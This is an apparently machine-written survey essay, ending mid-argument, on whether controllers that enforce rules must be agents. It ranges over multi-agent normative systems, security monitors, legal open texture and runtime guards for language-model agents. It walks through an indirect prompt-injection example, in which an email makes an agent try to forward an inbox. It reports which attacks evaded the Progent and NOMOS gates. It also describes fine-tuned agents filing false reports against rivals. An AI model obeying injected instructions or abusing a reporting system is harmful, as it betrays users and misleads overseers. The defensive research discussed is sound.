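# Must a Controller That Enforces Rules Be an Agent, and Who Controls It?

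## What it takes to enforce a rule on an agent

Rule enforcement covers everything that a society, an organisation or a computer system does to get its members to follow its rules. Courts, referees, tax inspectors and turnstiles all enforce rules. Lawyers and economists have long studied enforcement. Computer scientists also study it because they build multi-agent systems, in which many programs, written by different people for different purposes, trade and negotiate with one another. They call such a system normative if explicit rules govern what the programs do.

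A rule, or norm, is a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in a kind of situation. The governed agent is the one the rule applies to. A controller is whatever makes that agent keep the rule, whether a device, a program, a person or an institution. The definition is this broad because people disagree about whether a controller must be an agent. Some hold that a fixed mechanism is enough. Others hold that applying rules takes judgement, so the controller would also be an agent and could make mistakes or neglect its work. Another proposal is to use a predictor, a system that estimates whether conduct breaks a rule but has no goals of its own.

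### Recognising, deciding, acting

A controller has to recognise that a rule applies to the situation in front of it, decide whether the governed agent has broken the rule, and act on the result. A parking warden who comes across a van in a loading bay must notice that the bay has a time limit, work out whether the van has overstayed, and write the ticket. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a model that gives each task to a separate component. A Detector picks out actions that fall under some norm. An Evaluator determines whether the action violates the norm and which sanction, if any, should follow. An Executor applies the sanction. (The model also has a component with the name "Controller", but its job is much narrower: it watches whether earlier sanctions had any effect.)

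A short program by Yan and colleagues includes all three tasks. It governs two software agents, alice and bob. When a certain value rises above 5, alice has three seconds to bring about a given state. If alice does not, and has no emergency on record, the program creates a fine. In the worked example, the value is 20 and the multiplier is 10, so bob must impose a fine of 200 on alice within two seconds. If bob fails to do so, a further sanction requires bob's removal from the system, so bob is both alice's controller and a governed agent.

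The programmers made everything in this program easy to recognise. The value is a number, the deadline is a clock reading, and an emergency is a fact that the database either contains or lacks, so nobody has to work out what counts as one. Human rules are full of general terms with unclear edges, such as "emergency", and these terms are a main reason for thinking that a controller needs judgement.

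### Two senses of "agent"

Whether bob is an agent depends on what "agent" means. In a thin sense, an agent is anything that responds to its inputs so as to reach some state. A thermostat is an agent in this sense because it measures the temperature and switches the boiler on and off until the room reaches the set point. In a thick sense, which covers most adults but no thermostats, an agent has beliefs and aims, chooses its actions based on both, and can choose whether to comply with a rule.

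Computer scientists often work somewhere between the two. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) repeats Wooldridge and Jennings's (1995) definition of an agent as autonomous, reactive, proactive and socially able, which doesn't mention rules. But the first workshop on normative multi-agent systems, in 2005, included in its definition of the field that agents can decide whether to follow the system's norms. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with process models, which are diagrams of the steps open to each participant. Duties and powers are meaningful only because an agent need not take a step just because it is available.

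Between the thermostat and the person there is room for finer grades. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, a 2007 paper whose Latin title means "where there is law, there is sanction", take four of them from a thesis by Verhagen (2000):

- Reactive agents do what their surroundings and their own construction dictate.
- Plan-autonomous agents choose their own route to a goal, but the goal is built in or comes from someone else's request.
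- Goal-autonomous agents decide which goals to pursue.
- Norm-autonomous agents can choose goals according to whether the norms make them legitimate, and can judge the legitimacy of other agents' goals too.

The paper uses these grades to address a question about sanctions. A norm-autonomous agent, the top grade, understands a fine as a penalty and can count it as a cost of doing business, whereas to an agent of a lower grade it is just another event that follows an action. But the top grade also seems to describe a controller, since it includes judging what others are up to. Controllers must be agents in this thick sense if enforcing a rule takes that ability, but not if a device of the lowest grade can get the same result. People's answers to whether a controller must be an agent often depend on which sense of "agent" they have in mind, so two people can agree on every fact about a speed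 camera and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Preventing violations and responding to them

A controller can enforce rules in two ways, by regimentation or by reactive enforcement. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, credits Jones and Sergot (1993) with bringing this distinction into the field. Regimentation makes a violation impossible. For example, a web shop regiments the rule that customers pay by releasing no goods until the customer has consented to a card payment. Reactive enforcement leaves violations possible, then detects them and responds. A library cannot stop borrowers from keeping books too long, so it charges them a penalty.

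Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, put this in exact terms. They draw the possible histories of a system as a tree, with states for its nodes and actions for its branches, and write a norm as

$$pre \rightarrow [a]\,viol$$

In words, if the conditions *pre* hold, doing action *a* always leads to a state labeled *viol*, for violation. The paper's example is a robot arm that must not move a block while another sits on top of it. At the start, the arm gets a payoff of 1 for the forbidden move and 0 for the permitted one. Regimentation deletes the forbidden branch from the tree. Perfect enforcement, as the paper calls it, keeps the branch and swaps the payoffs, so the arm can still make the forbidden move, but doing so would be irrational.

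At least one case falls awkwardly between regimentation and enforcement. Suppose a rule forbids throwing a six. Nobody can prevent sixes in advance without forbidding the throw itself, but a system can let the die roll and then undo the throw if a six comes up. Grossi and colleagues treat this as a softer kind of regimentation. It could also be called very fast enforcement, since the controller has to check the outcome before it can act.

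Regimentation proper takes two forms, which *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* (Criado, Argente and colleagues) calls mediation and hard-wiring. In mediation, agents reach resources and communication channels only through a trusted go-between, which stops forbidden actions. Hard-wiring alters the agents' own mental states to fit the norms. This requires access to those states, which the operator of an open marketplace for other people's software does not have. Ghoroghi proposes mediation for buildings in which AI agents run the heating and other services. A digital twin, a continuously updated model of the building, would stand between the agents' decisions and the equipment and block any command that broke the rules. Ghoroghi warns that the twin is itself a model, liable to calibration errors and sensor drift, and that somebody has to audit it.

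Often nobody can regiment a rule. Noriega and colleagues note that in ordinary commerce no one can prevent a seller from failing to ship the goods or a buyer from refusing to pay. A bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account in its own ledger, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Marino and colleagues describe a broker that goes bankrupt while holding goods an owner has told it to sell. The bankruptcy ends the broker's legal power to sell the goods, but it can still sell them in practice because they are still in its shop.

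Even where regimentation is possible, it may be too burdensome. The 2007 paper by Grossi and colleagues imagines a postal service in which the deliverer waits while each addressee opens the parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. This would prevent the delivery of damaged goods but make the post extremely slow. Rule-makers also cannot foresee every circumstance, and an agent on the spot may have good reason to break a rule and accept the consequences. There is also a conceptual worry, since a constraint nobody can violate, as Noriega and colleagues observe, looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

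### Rules for the controller

Reactive enforcement works only if somebody looks for violations and responds to them, and institutions usually try to ensure this with more rules. Grossi and colleagues sort an institution's rules into three types, which they illustrate with Spain's National Transplant Organization. A *substantive norm* describes the conduct the institution wants from its members. For example, the organization may not use racial data when it allocates organs to patients. A *check norm* specifies when the controller must look for violations, as when the inspecting authority should carry out random checks every two months. A *reaction norm* specifies what must follow when the controller finds a violation, such as a fine that the hospital has to pay.

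The substantive norm binds the people who allocate organs. The other two norms bind the controller, and they can be ignored like any other rule. For example, an inspector can skip the March visit, or an official can find racial data in the files and not levy a fine.

Besides inspecting at random, an institution can watch all the time, as a referee does at a match, or wait for complaints. If it waits for complaints, it must find out whether each one is true, which, according to the 2007 paper, requires something like a tribunal. Sometimes an institution has little choice but to rely on complaints. Criado and colleagues modelled a market in water rights and found that some of its rules governed conduct that could not be observed from within the market, so violations came to light only when the parties had a dispute. Some reaction norms fix the response, while others, as Noriega and colleagues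 note, let enforcers judge whether to impose a sanction at all. It is hard to see how a thermostat could apply a norm that requires such judgement.

### Chess with three kinds of controller

The same rules can produce very different games depending on who or what enforces them, and Grossi and colleagues show this with chess.

First, suppose that the players play chess on a computer and the software permits only legal moves. The controller is the part of the program that checks each attempted move against the rules. It needs only the position, the move and a little history (castling, for example, is illegal once the king has moved). It cannot overlook a move, because every move must pass through it to reach the board, and it does not have to choose a sanction. However, the programmer must specify in advance which moves are possible in every situation. The paper compares this arrangement to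 AMELI, a software platform that attaches a "governor" to every agent and lets only allowed actions through.

In another version of the game, the players can make the illegal moves that the software ruled out, but an automatic referee recognises every one and always reacts. A player might make an illegal move on purpose, to distract the opponent or to signal something, and accept the response. The referee performs all three tasks of enforcement, since it observes what happened on the board, classifies it and applies the right reaction. But it is an agent only in the thin sense, because its designer has regimented the check norm and the reaction norm, and it therefore cannot choose whether to perform these tasks.

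The third version is a live contest with a fallible referee. The referee ought to watch the board and, on seeing an illegal move, point it out, suspend the game and order the player to take the move back. Players can also report suspected illegal moves. The referee must be attentive, know the rules and be willing to act, since a referee can see an illegal move and let it pass. The contest therefore has a committee with a duty to annul a game that the referee's faults have spoiled, but the committee may fail in that duty too. Grossi and colleagues accept that one could keep adding such levels forever, and judge that two are reasonably sufficient for chess, though not in any absolute sense. Because cheating may now go unnoticed, trust starts to matter, and a player who keeps to the rules earns some credit with the opponent.

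In 2007 the paper treated this third version as unrealistic for software. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) recounts that classic multi-agent systems used "guardian" agents, which watched the others and imposed fines or exclusion. But the institution's designer programmed its enforcers and could assume they would act as the institution required, whereas a police officer has private goals and beliefs that no institution can inspect. According to a footnote in the 2007 paper, that assumption might not last, since institutions could one day hire outside agents as enforcers.

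*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations in which language-model agents compete for rewards and can report one another's violations. In the simplest scheme, any report removed its target at once. Half the agents in each population were "bad", and in one set of runs these were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. In two of the three simulations, one of social-media marketing and one of rival chatbot services, these models filed many false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to misuse the reports. Rule-keeping agents disappeared nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the third simulation, a shared fishery where overfishing by one agent hurts the rest, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because accurate reports benefited them. The scheme's obvious flaw was that no one decided whether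 the accused had broken a rule before punishing them. Schemes that kept a running score of each agent's reliability, and penalised repeated abuse more heavily, did better.

Must a controller be an agent in the thick sense, or can something that makes no choices carry out all three tasks? And who, or what, controls the controller? The second question is harder if the controller can make choices, because it can then neglect its duty. The chess software can't do that, and if it malfunctions, a programmer repairs it. In the block-moving example, Grossi and colleagues replace the automatic change of payoffs with a second agent whose role is to punish violations and reward compliance. That agent can reward a violation instead, so whether the rule holds depends on what the agent stands to gain.

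## The case for a fixed mechanism

In the block-moving example, the rule held only as long as the second agent gained something by enforcing it. A household circuit breaker enforces a rule without any such gain. The rule is that the wiring in a wall may not carry enough current to overheat. In a common design, the current runs through a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms. When the strip bends far enough, it releases a spring that opens a switch. A short circuit produces a much larger surge, which causes an electromagnet to open the same switch at once.

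A household circuit breaker performs all three tasks of a controller. It registers the current, has a built-in limit, and cuts the power when the current exceeds that limit. It needs no model of the appliances in the house or the people who use them. A controller can therefore be far simpler than the system it governs. It only has to be as complex as its rule requires, and the breaker's rule concerns only current. A breaker can fail, for example if its contacts weld shut, but nobody can bribe it or persuade it to make an exception.

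The breaker is an agent in the thin sense, as a thermostat is. The case for a fixed mechanism is that a controller needs to be nothing more. Such a device can enforce more than very simple rules about very simple quantities, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules it can enforce.

### Watching and stopping

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies programs that watch another program, the target, one step at a time and terminate it if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a program, called an execution monitor, has information about the target's steps so far and its next step, but not about what the target will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

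Schneider showed that a rule must meet three conditions before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- The rule must sort runs of the program one at a time. Whether a run is acceptable cannot depend on what happens in other runs.
- Nothing that happens after a violation can make up for it. The target might halt at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad step pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
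- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject it at some particular point.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. If $\sigma$ is a run and $P(\sigma)$ means that the run obeys the rule, then $P$ is a safety property when

$$\neg P(\sigma)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma\ \ \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\ \neg P(\tau)$$

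Every run that breaks the rule has a finite opening stretch $\sigma'$ such that every run $\tau$ beginning with $\sigma'$ also breaks the rule.

To enforce such a rule, Schneider uses a security automaton. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, and transitions that specify which steps the target may take in each state and which state comes next. If the current state has no transition for a step, the monitor terminates the target. His first example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Suppose that the files are secret. The automaton needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it starts in "no file read". In that state, reading a file moves it to "file read", and any other step leaves it where it is. In "file read", any step except sending a message leaves it where it is, and there is no transition for sending a message. A short run might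 go like this:

| Step the program attempts | State before the step | Transition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | No file read | Stay | Allowed |
| Read a secret file | No file read | Move to "file read" | Allowed |
| Do a calculation | File read | Stay | Allowed |
| Read another secret file | File read | Stay | Allowed |
| Send a message | File read | None | Program terminated |

The program attempts the same step at the beginning and at the end, but the automaton allows it only at the beginning. To do this, the automaton needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. It does not represent what a secret is or why anyone would keep one.

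Automata of this kind also combine easily. A security officer with fifty rules can write fifty small automata and run them side by side, and the target may take a step only if all of them have a transition for it. Schneider assumes that every relevant step reaches the automaton and that the target cannot tamper with the automaton. Engineers have to ensure both by other means.

Some familiar rules, such as "every request is eventually answered", are not safety properties. However long a request has waited, the answer may still come, so the record never contains a violation that would trigger the monitor. In Schneider's example from commerce, an automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service. But it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may simply do nothing.

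Monitors also fail to enforce limits on information flow, but for a different reason. Suppose a program with access to a secret number prints 7. The output reveals nothing if the program prints 7 whatever the secret is, but it reveals the whole secret if the program prints the secret itself. Telling whether there is a leak requires comparing what the program prints for different secrets. The rule is therefore about a set of runs, but a monitor observes only the current one.

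In practice, engineers who want to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can handle, such as the rule against sending messages after reading a file. This rule stops a program from sending out what it has read, but it also stops the program from sending a birthday greeting. Schneider points out that replacing a rule with a stricter one never lets a violation through, and that the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run. So a simple mechanism can often make up for what it cannot detect by forbidding more, but it then blocks some harmless actions that users want to take.

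### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitor can only allow a step or terminate the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed a monitor with more options, which they call an edit automaton. It can suppress an action, so that the action has no effect outside the program, and it can insert an action that the program did not attempt at that moment. By doing both, it can hold actions back and release them later.

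One of their examples is the rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. Suppose a program opens an account, changes a balance and then performs the audit. The edit automaton suppresses and stores the first two actions, and the program carries on as if they had gone through. When the program attempts the audit, the automaton releases all three actions in their original order. If the program never attempts an audit, none of its actions take effect, and a run in which nothing happens obeys the rule. The automaton cannot make the program perform an audit, so it enforces the rule by holding back all other actions until the program attempts one. Databases use the same technique for transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all.

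This is a rule of the "eventually" kind, which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a wider class of rules, the infinite renewal properties. The proof assumes that a run with no actions obeys the rule and that a computer can check whether any finite run does. A rule belongs to this class if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its opening stretches do. The automaton needs these stretches because it can safely release what it has stored at the end of each one. The class includes every safety property, some rules of the "eventually" kind, and some mixtures. Their standard for enforcement is also demanding, since the monitor's output must always obey the rule, and a run that already obeys it must come out unchanged.

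An edit automaton still cannot always enforce the rule that whoever opens a resource must eventually close it. With one resource, each opening and closing forms a transaction, which the automaton can hold back until it is complete and then release. With two, uses can overlap forever: users open the first, open the second, close the first, reopen it, close the second, reopen it, and so on. Every opening gets its closing, so the run obeys the rule, but after the start at least one resource is always open, so the automaton can never release what it holds. Overlapping requests and answers have the same structure, so an edit automaton still cannot enforce "every request is eventually answered" for a server with several customers at once.

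The technique also requires that the monitor can withhold an action from the outside world while the program continues. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot wait to see what the program does with the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email, because nobody replies to an email they have not received.

### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable too. "Nobody may have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by terminating the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it.

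Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this observation into the theory. They distinguish actions that the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock, and compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can enforce the rule by counting ticks after a failure and blocking logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, the run still obeys the rule, because the delivery could come before the next tick, so the monitor may not terminate it. If no delivery comes, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. A rule is enforceable only if every violation is caused by an action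 that the monitor could have blocked.

Basin and colleagues also show that when a rule is written in a regular language, the kind that a finite automaton can recognise, an algorithm can determine whether the rule is enforceable and, if it is, construct the monitor. For the richer context-free languages, no algorithm can determine enforceability in every case.

A monitor may also be able to block an action but not insert it, or insert it but not block it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore sorts actions into four kinds. A monitor can both block and insert controllable actions. It can only insert others, such as a delay, which it cannot remove once it has happened. It can only block a third kind, such as an email, because it cannot write one that the program never requested. It can only observe the fourth kind. Schneider's monitors are the special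 case in which the monitor can block every action, and the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues are the special case in which it can both block and insert every action.

None of these limits supports the view that a controller has to be an agent. A human supervisor who could only watch the program and shut it down could not guarantee a delivery within three units of time either, because people cannot stop time from passing. The limits come from what the controller can do and what information it receives. Where more information helps, another mechanism can sometimes supply it. Schneider mentions compilers and theorem-provers, which analyse a program's text to infer properties of all its possible runs, and proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule. A computer checks the proof before running the program, which then needs no monitor.

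### Governors

The designers of electronic institutions applied the same idea to societies of software agents. An electronic institution is a computer system in which agents from different owners deal with one another, for example in an auction. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such institutions as an early governance layer, which constrains agents through roles and through protocols that the designers set in advance. On the AMELI platform, each agent's governor enforces these protocols.

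Suppose an agent in the buyer role tries to bid after an auction has closed. The protocol does not allow bids at that stage, so the governor does not pass the bid on. To decide this, the governor needs the agent's role, the stage of the auction and the type of message, much as a security automaton needs its current state and the next step. It does not need the agent's reasons for bidding, an assessment of whether the price is sensible, or details of how the agent works inside, which may be a trade secret. Unlike Schneider's monitor, a governor can refuse an action without shutting down the agent. Schneider considered this variation and concluded that letting monitors notify the monitored system would not let them enforce any more rules.

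A governor can check only what passes through it, so it could not enforce the rules about unobservable conduct in the water-rights market.

Qin and colleagues tested a modern relative of the governor on simulated robots. Their rule layer checks each action a robot's planner proposes before the robot carries it out, then monitors the action while it is under way. In 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It did less well when conditions changed after an action had begun. In these cases, the robots always continued unsafely without the layer, and did so 22.2% of the time with it. The difference makes sense because a proposed action is a single event with a name and parameters, while trouble during a movement has to be detected from measurements such as forces and distances, and someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as trouble.

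### Permission rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model affects the world mostly through tool calls, which a simple program can check against fixed rules. A tool call is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and some arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a text. The program can check these calls even though the agent works in ordinary language and may respond differently to the same prompt on different days.

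Many of the tests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent tries to do so.

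Progent puts a rule checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is the user. The checker checks forbidding rules before permitting ones and blocks any call that no rule covers. In the example, no rule allows sending email, so the checker blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

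The right permissions differ from task to task, and nobody wants to write a new set of rules for every request. In Progent a language model writes them. It drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, for example when the to-do list turns out to require Slack. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then compares the set of calls that the new policy allows, $A(P')$, with the set that the old one allows, $A(P)$. If

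$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

then the new policy permits nothing new and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses all such changes. The language model can therefore be fooled into asking for wider permissions, but it cannot grant them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, using gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Newer models resist more attacks without help, but with claude-sonnet-4 as the agent, Progent still cut the share on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

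Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent's rules as without them, with a marginal drop for some models. With a cruder defence, which removes whole tools regardless of their arguments, agents completed fewer tasks than with Progent and fewer attacks were stopped. CaMeL, another 2025 design, uses the user's request to determine how data may flow between tools. Shi and colleagues think it requires changes inside the agent and makes the agent less useful.

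These main results come from a setting that accepted every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect, and the protection came from the policies that the language model wrote and the checker that applied them. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the model wrote one policy at the start and never changed it, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it. Such review may not be much work, because only 6% of the changes required approval.

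*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a language in which people can write such rules themselves. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, the user is asked for confirmation. Other responses are to stop the agent, take a preset action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. If a language model is used, the controller is no longer a fixed mechanism.

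Wang and colleagues tested rules for three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions across 25 types of vulnerability. For simulated household robots, they eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of task. For self-driving cars in situations that invite law-breaking, they prevented every violation. Checking the rules took milliseconds. These results don't measure how many harmless tasks the rules disrupted. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. For the household robots, over 95% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. They kept the cars within the law in only five of eight scenarios.

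A more recent system, *NOMOS* (2026), compiles policies written in ordinary prose into gates that check tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against two undefended models in 46.5% and 44.1% of cases, and none succeeded with the gates. In the Slack tasks, the undefended rates were 70.5% and 59.0%. With the gates, one fell to zero and the other to 10.5%, but none of the successes in that 10.5% involved a harmful tool call that the gate let through. The benchmark also counts attacks as successful when they only change what the agent writes, and sometimes when the agent attempts a call that the gate blocks.

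The few attacks that got past the gates in *NOMOS* are more informative than the averages. In the travel tasks, both models created a calendar event an attacker wanted, because the compiled rule was weaker than the written policy's clause. One model also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The gate worked as intended, since the written policy did not forbid this. In the banking tasks, attackers diverted payments to already known payees, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks.

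### Who names the events

The main objection to a fixed mechanism is that it responds only to events its designers have already named. Schneider acknowledges that his automaton prevents messages only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, and some of these may be deep in the target. Wang and colleagues' rules rely on checks with names like "is destructive command" and "is fragile object". Somebody has to decide which commands are destructive and which objects are fragile, and these terms, like "emergency", have unclear boundaries.

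*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed records of agents' behaviour through three AgentSpec rules, which covered destructive file deletion, sending data out through web requests, and access to system files. The test was meant to detect failures well outside these rules, such as an agent drifting out of its role or rewriting its own goal. A rule about deleting files can catch an agent that has rewritten its goal only if the agent also deletes a file.

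Defenders of fixed mechanisms can reply that judgement belongs with the people who design the mechanism. The designers exercise it in advance, and the mechanism only has to carry out the result. An electrician chooses the rating of a circuit breaker, and the breaker doesn't need an electrician's judgement to apply it. If the designers overlooked something, they can add to the design. For example, a current strong enough to kill a person can be far too weak to trip an ordinary breaker, so engineers developed the residual-current device. It compares the current flowing out with the current coming back and cuts the power if some is missing, since the missing current may be going through somebody's body into the ground. The device can respond to this sign of danger without the insight that the engineers needed to find it.

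The reply works as long as such a sign exists. Alglave and Cousot (2026) state this condition exactly in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. A guard can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if any two situations that give it the same observations call for the same decision. If they call for different decisions, a guard that must never let a violation through has to refuse both. The residual-current device fails this condition when a person touches both the live and the neutral wire. All the current comes back, so the device cannot distinguish the person from a lamp. It allows both, because refusing both would cut off every lamp in the house.

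The diverted payments in *NOMOS* seem similar. A payment to a known payee may be what the user wants or what an attacker wants, and the tool call could be identical. Shi and colleagues say Progent isn't meant to handle such attacks, for example tricking an agent into booking one legitimate hotel instead of another. On ASB, most attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust. In that case, an agent with judgement would do no better than the mechanism unless it had more information.

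A designer can have the mechanism refuse every event that nobody has named. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for a company that sells such a system, argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody can list an AI agent's actions in advance, because the agent chooses them as it goes along. Their system refuses any action that it has no definition for and records the attempt, and a person then decides whether to define the action. They report no measurements of how well this works. The system does block unforeseen actions, but it also blocks useful ones until someone defines them. It does not stop an action like the diverted payment, which someone has already named and permitted.

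The reply also assumes that people finish making judgements before the mechanism starts work. This is true of the breaker, whose electrician left years ago, and of an AMELI governor, whose protocol is complete before the auction opens. It is less true of Oswal and Cadeddu's system, which needs a person to keep adding definitions, and it is not true of Progent, where a language model writes new permissions for every task and may revise them after reading material an attacker has planted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security still depends on the language model filtering out malicious instructions, and that people who write the policies by hand make mistakes. The solver partly addresses this objection, because a fooled model cannot widen the permissions by itself. But the solver determines only whether a change would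 widen them. Whoever approves the change must decide whether the task requires it. An approver that refuses everything is as fixed as a circuit breaker, but it also refuses changes that legitimate tasks need, like access to Slack for Alice's to-do list.

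## The case that applying rules takes judgement

Whoever approves an agent's request for wider permissions has to interpret what the user asked for. Judges do something similar when they apply a law written in ordinary words, and legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what this involves. The view that a controller has to be an agent starts from their arguments.

### Vehicles in the park

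Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that people could not communicate with a general word like "vehicle" unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts. Cases outside this core of settled meaning form what he calls a penumbra. They share some features with the standard cases but lack others. Legal philosophers call this feature of general terms open texture.

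Careful drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it, because people keep inventing things. Nobody drafting a park rule in 1958 could have had electric scooters in mind. Logic doesn't settle the case either. If the rule forbids all vehicles and a scooter is a vehicle, then the rule forbids scooters, but the dispute is about whether a scooter is a vehicle. Hart writes that "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him", and that someone must take responsibility for it. He suggests that a decision is better or worse according to some idea of what the law ought to be. A controller at the park gate would therefore need to detect features such as wheels and also have a view of what the rule is for.

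In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) holds that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, and Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law. In his view, ordinary cars seem like an easy case because a noisy car would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that was quiet or safety.

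*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes a core, and probably had little quarrel with the penumbra. If Hart is right, a mechanism could handle the core cases and pass the rest to a person. If Fuller is right, the mechanism can't always tell which cases to pass on, because any vehicle detector would classify the memorial truck as a core case.

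Neither view implies that every rule is hard to apply. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which defends the use of formally verified law to train legal AI, gives deadline calculations, tax computations and eligibility rules as examples of what programmers may be able to formalise. Courts also settle doubtful cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) stresses that Hart's system includes precedents, so a ruling on roller skates guides the next dispute about roller skates. But somebody still has to decide whether a skateboard is similar enough. Disagreement over words like "fairness" may never end. *Metis AI* (2026) groups such words with other cases in which a norm does not determine how it should be applied, and points out that the difficulty can arise without an opponent or any legal liability. A researcher faces it when privately wondering whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under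 a grant.

### What counts as personal data

Software that handles personal data has to apply a term with open texture. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name with a home address is a core case, but a list of the times at which a front door opened is harder to classify. If two hundred people use the door, the list reveals little about any of them, but if one person lives behind it, the list reveals when that person comes and goes, even though the database entries could be identical. Whether the entries identify anyone depends on what other information somebody could combine with them. A filter that searches for names and telephone numbers would let both lists through.

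*Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (2024) uses language models to check documents against the GDPR. It criticises earlier tools for examining one sentence at a time, and argues that a checker should use more context and justify its verdict instead of only attaching a label.

Some privacy rules also depend on purpose. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, mention a rule that a police officer should not hold more private information than an investigation needs. They remark that the real problem is determining when the officer has too much. Counting records won't settle this, because a file on a suspect may be essential at first but excessive once the officer has ruled that suspect out.

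### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Sometimes an agent should break a rule that plainly covers the case. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) describes a self-driving car that can greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People who regard such cars as safe will expect the car to break the rule, and a car that cannot do so will disappoint them.

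Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call a machine implicitly ethical if it meets people's expectations because it lacks the ability to violate them. An explicitly ethical machine evaluates its options and can get them wrong. Let $A$ be the machine's options, $G_\beta$ the options that people's expectations permit, and $C$ the options that would show the machine to be defective. One of the conditions for explicit ethical agency is

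$$(A \setminus G_\beta) \setminus C \neq \emptyset$$

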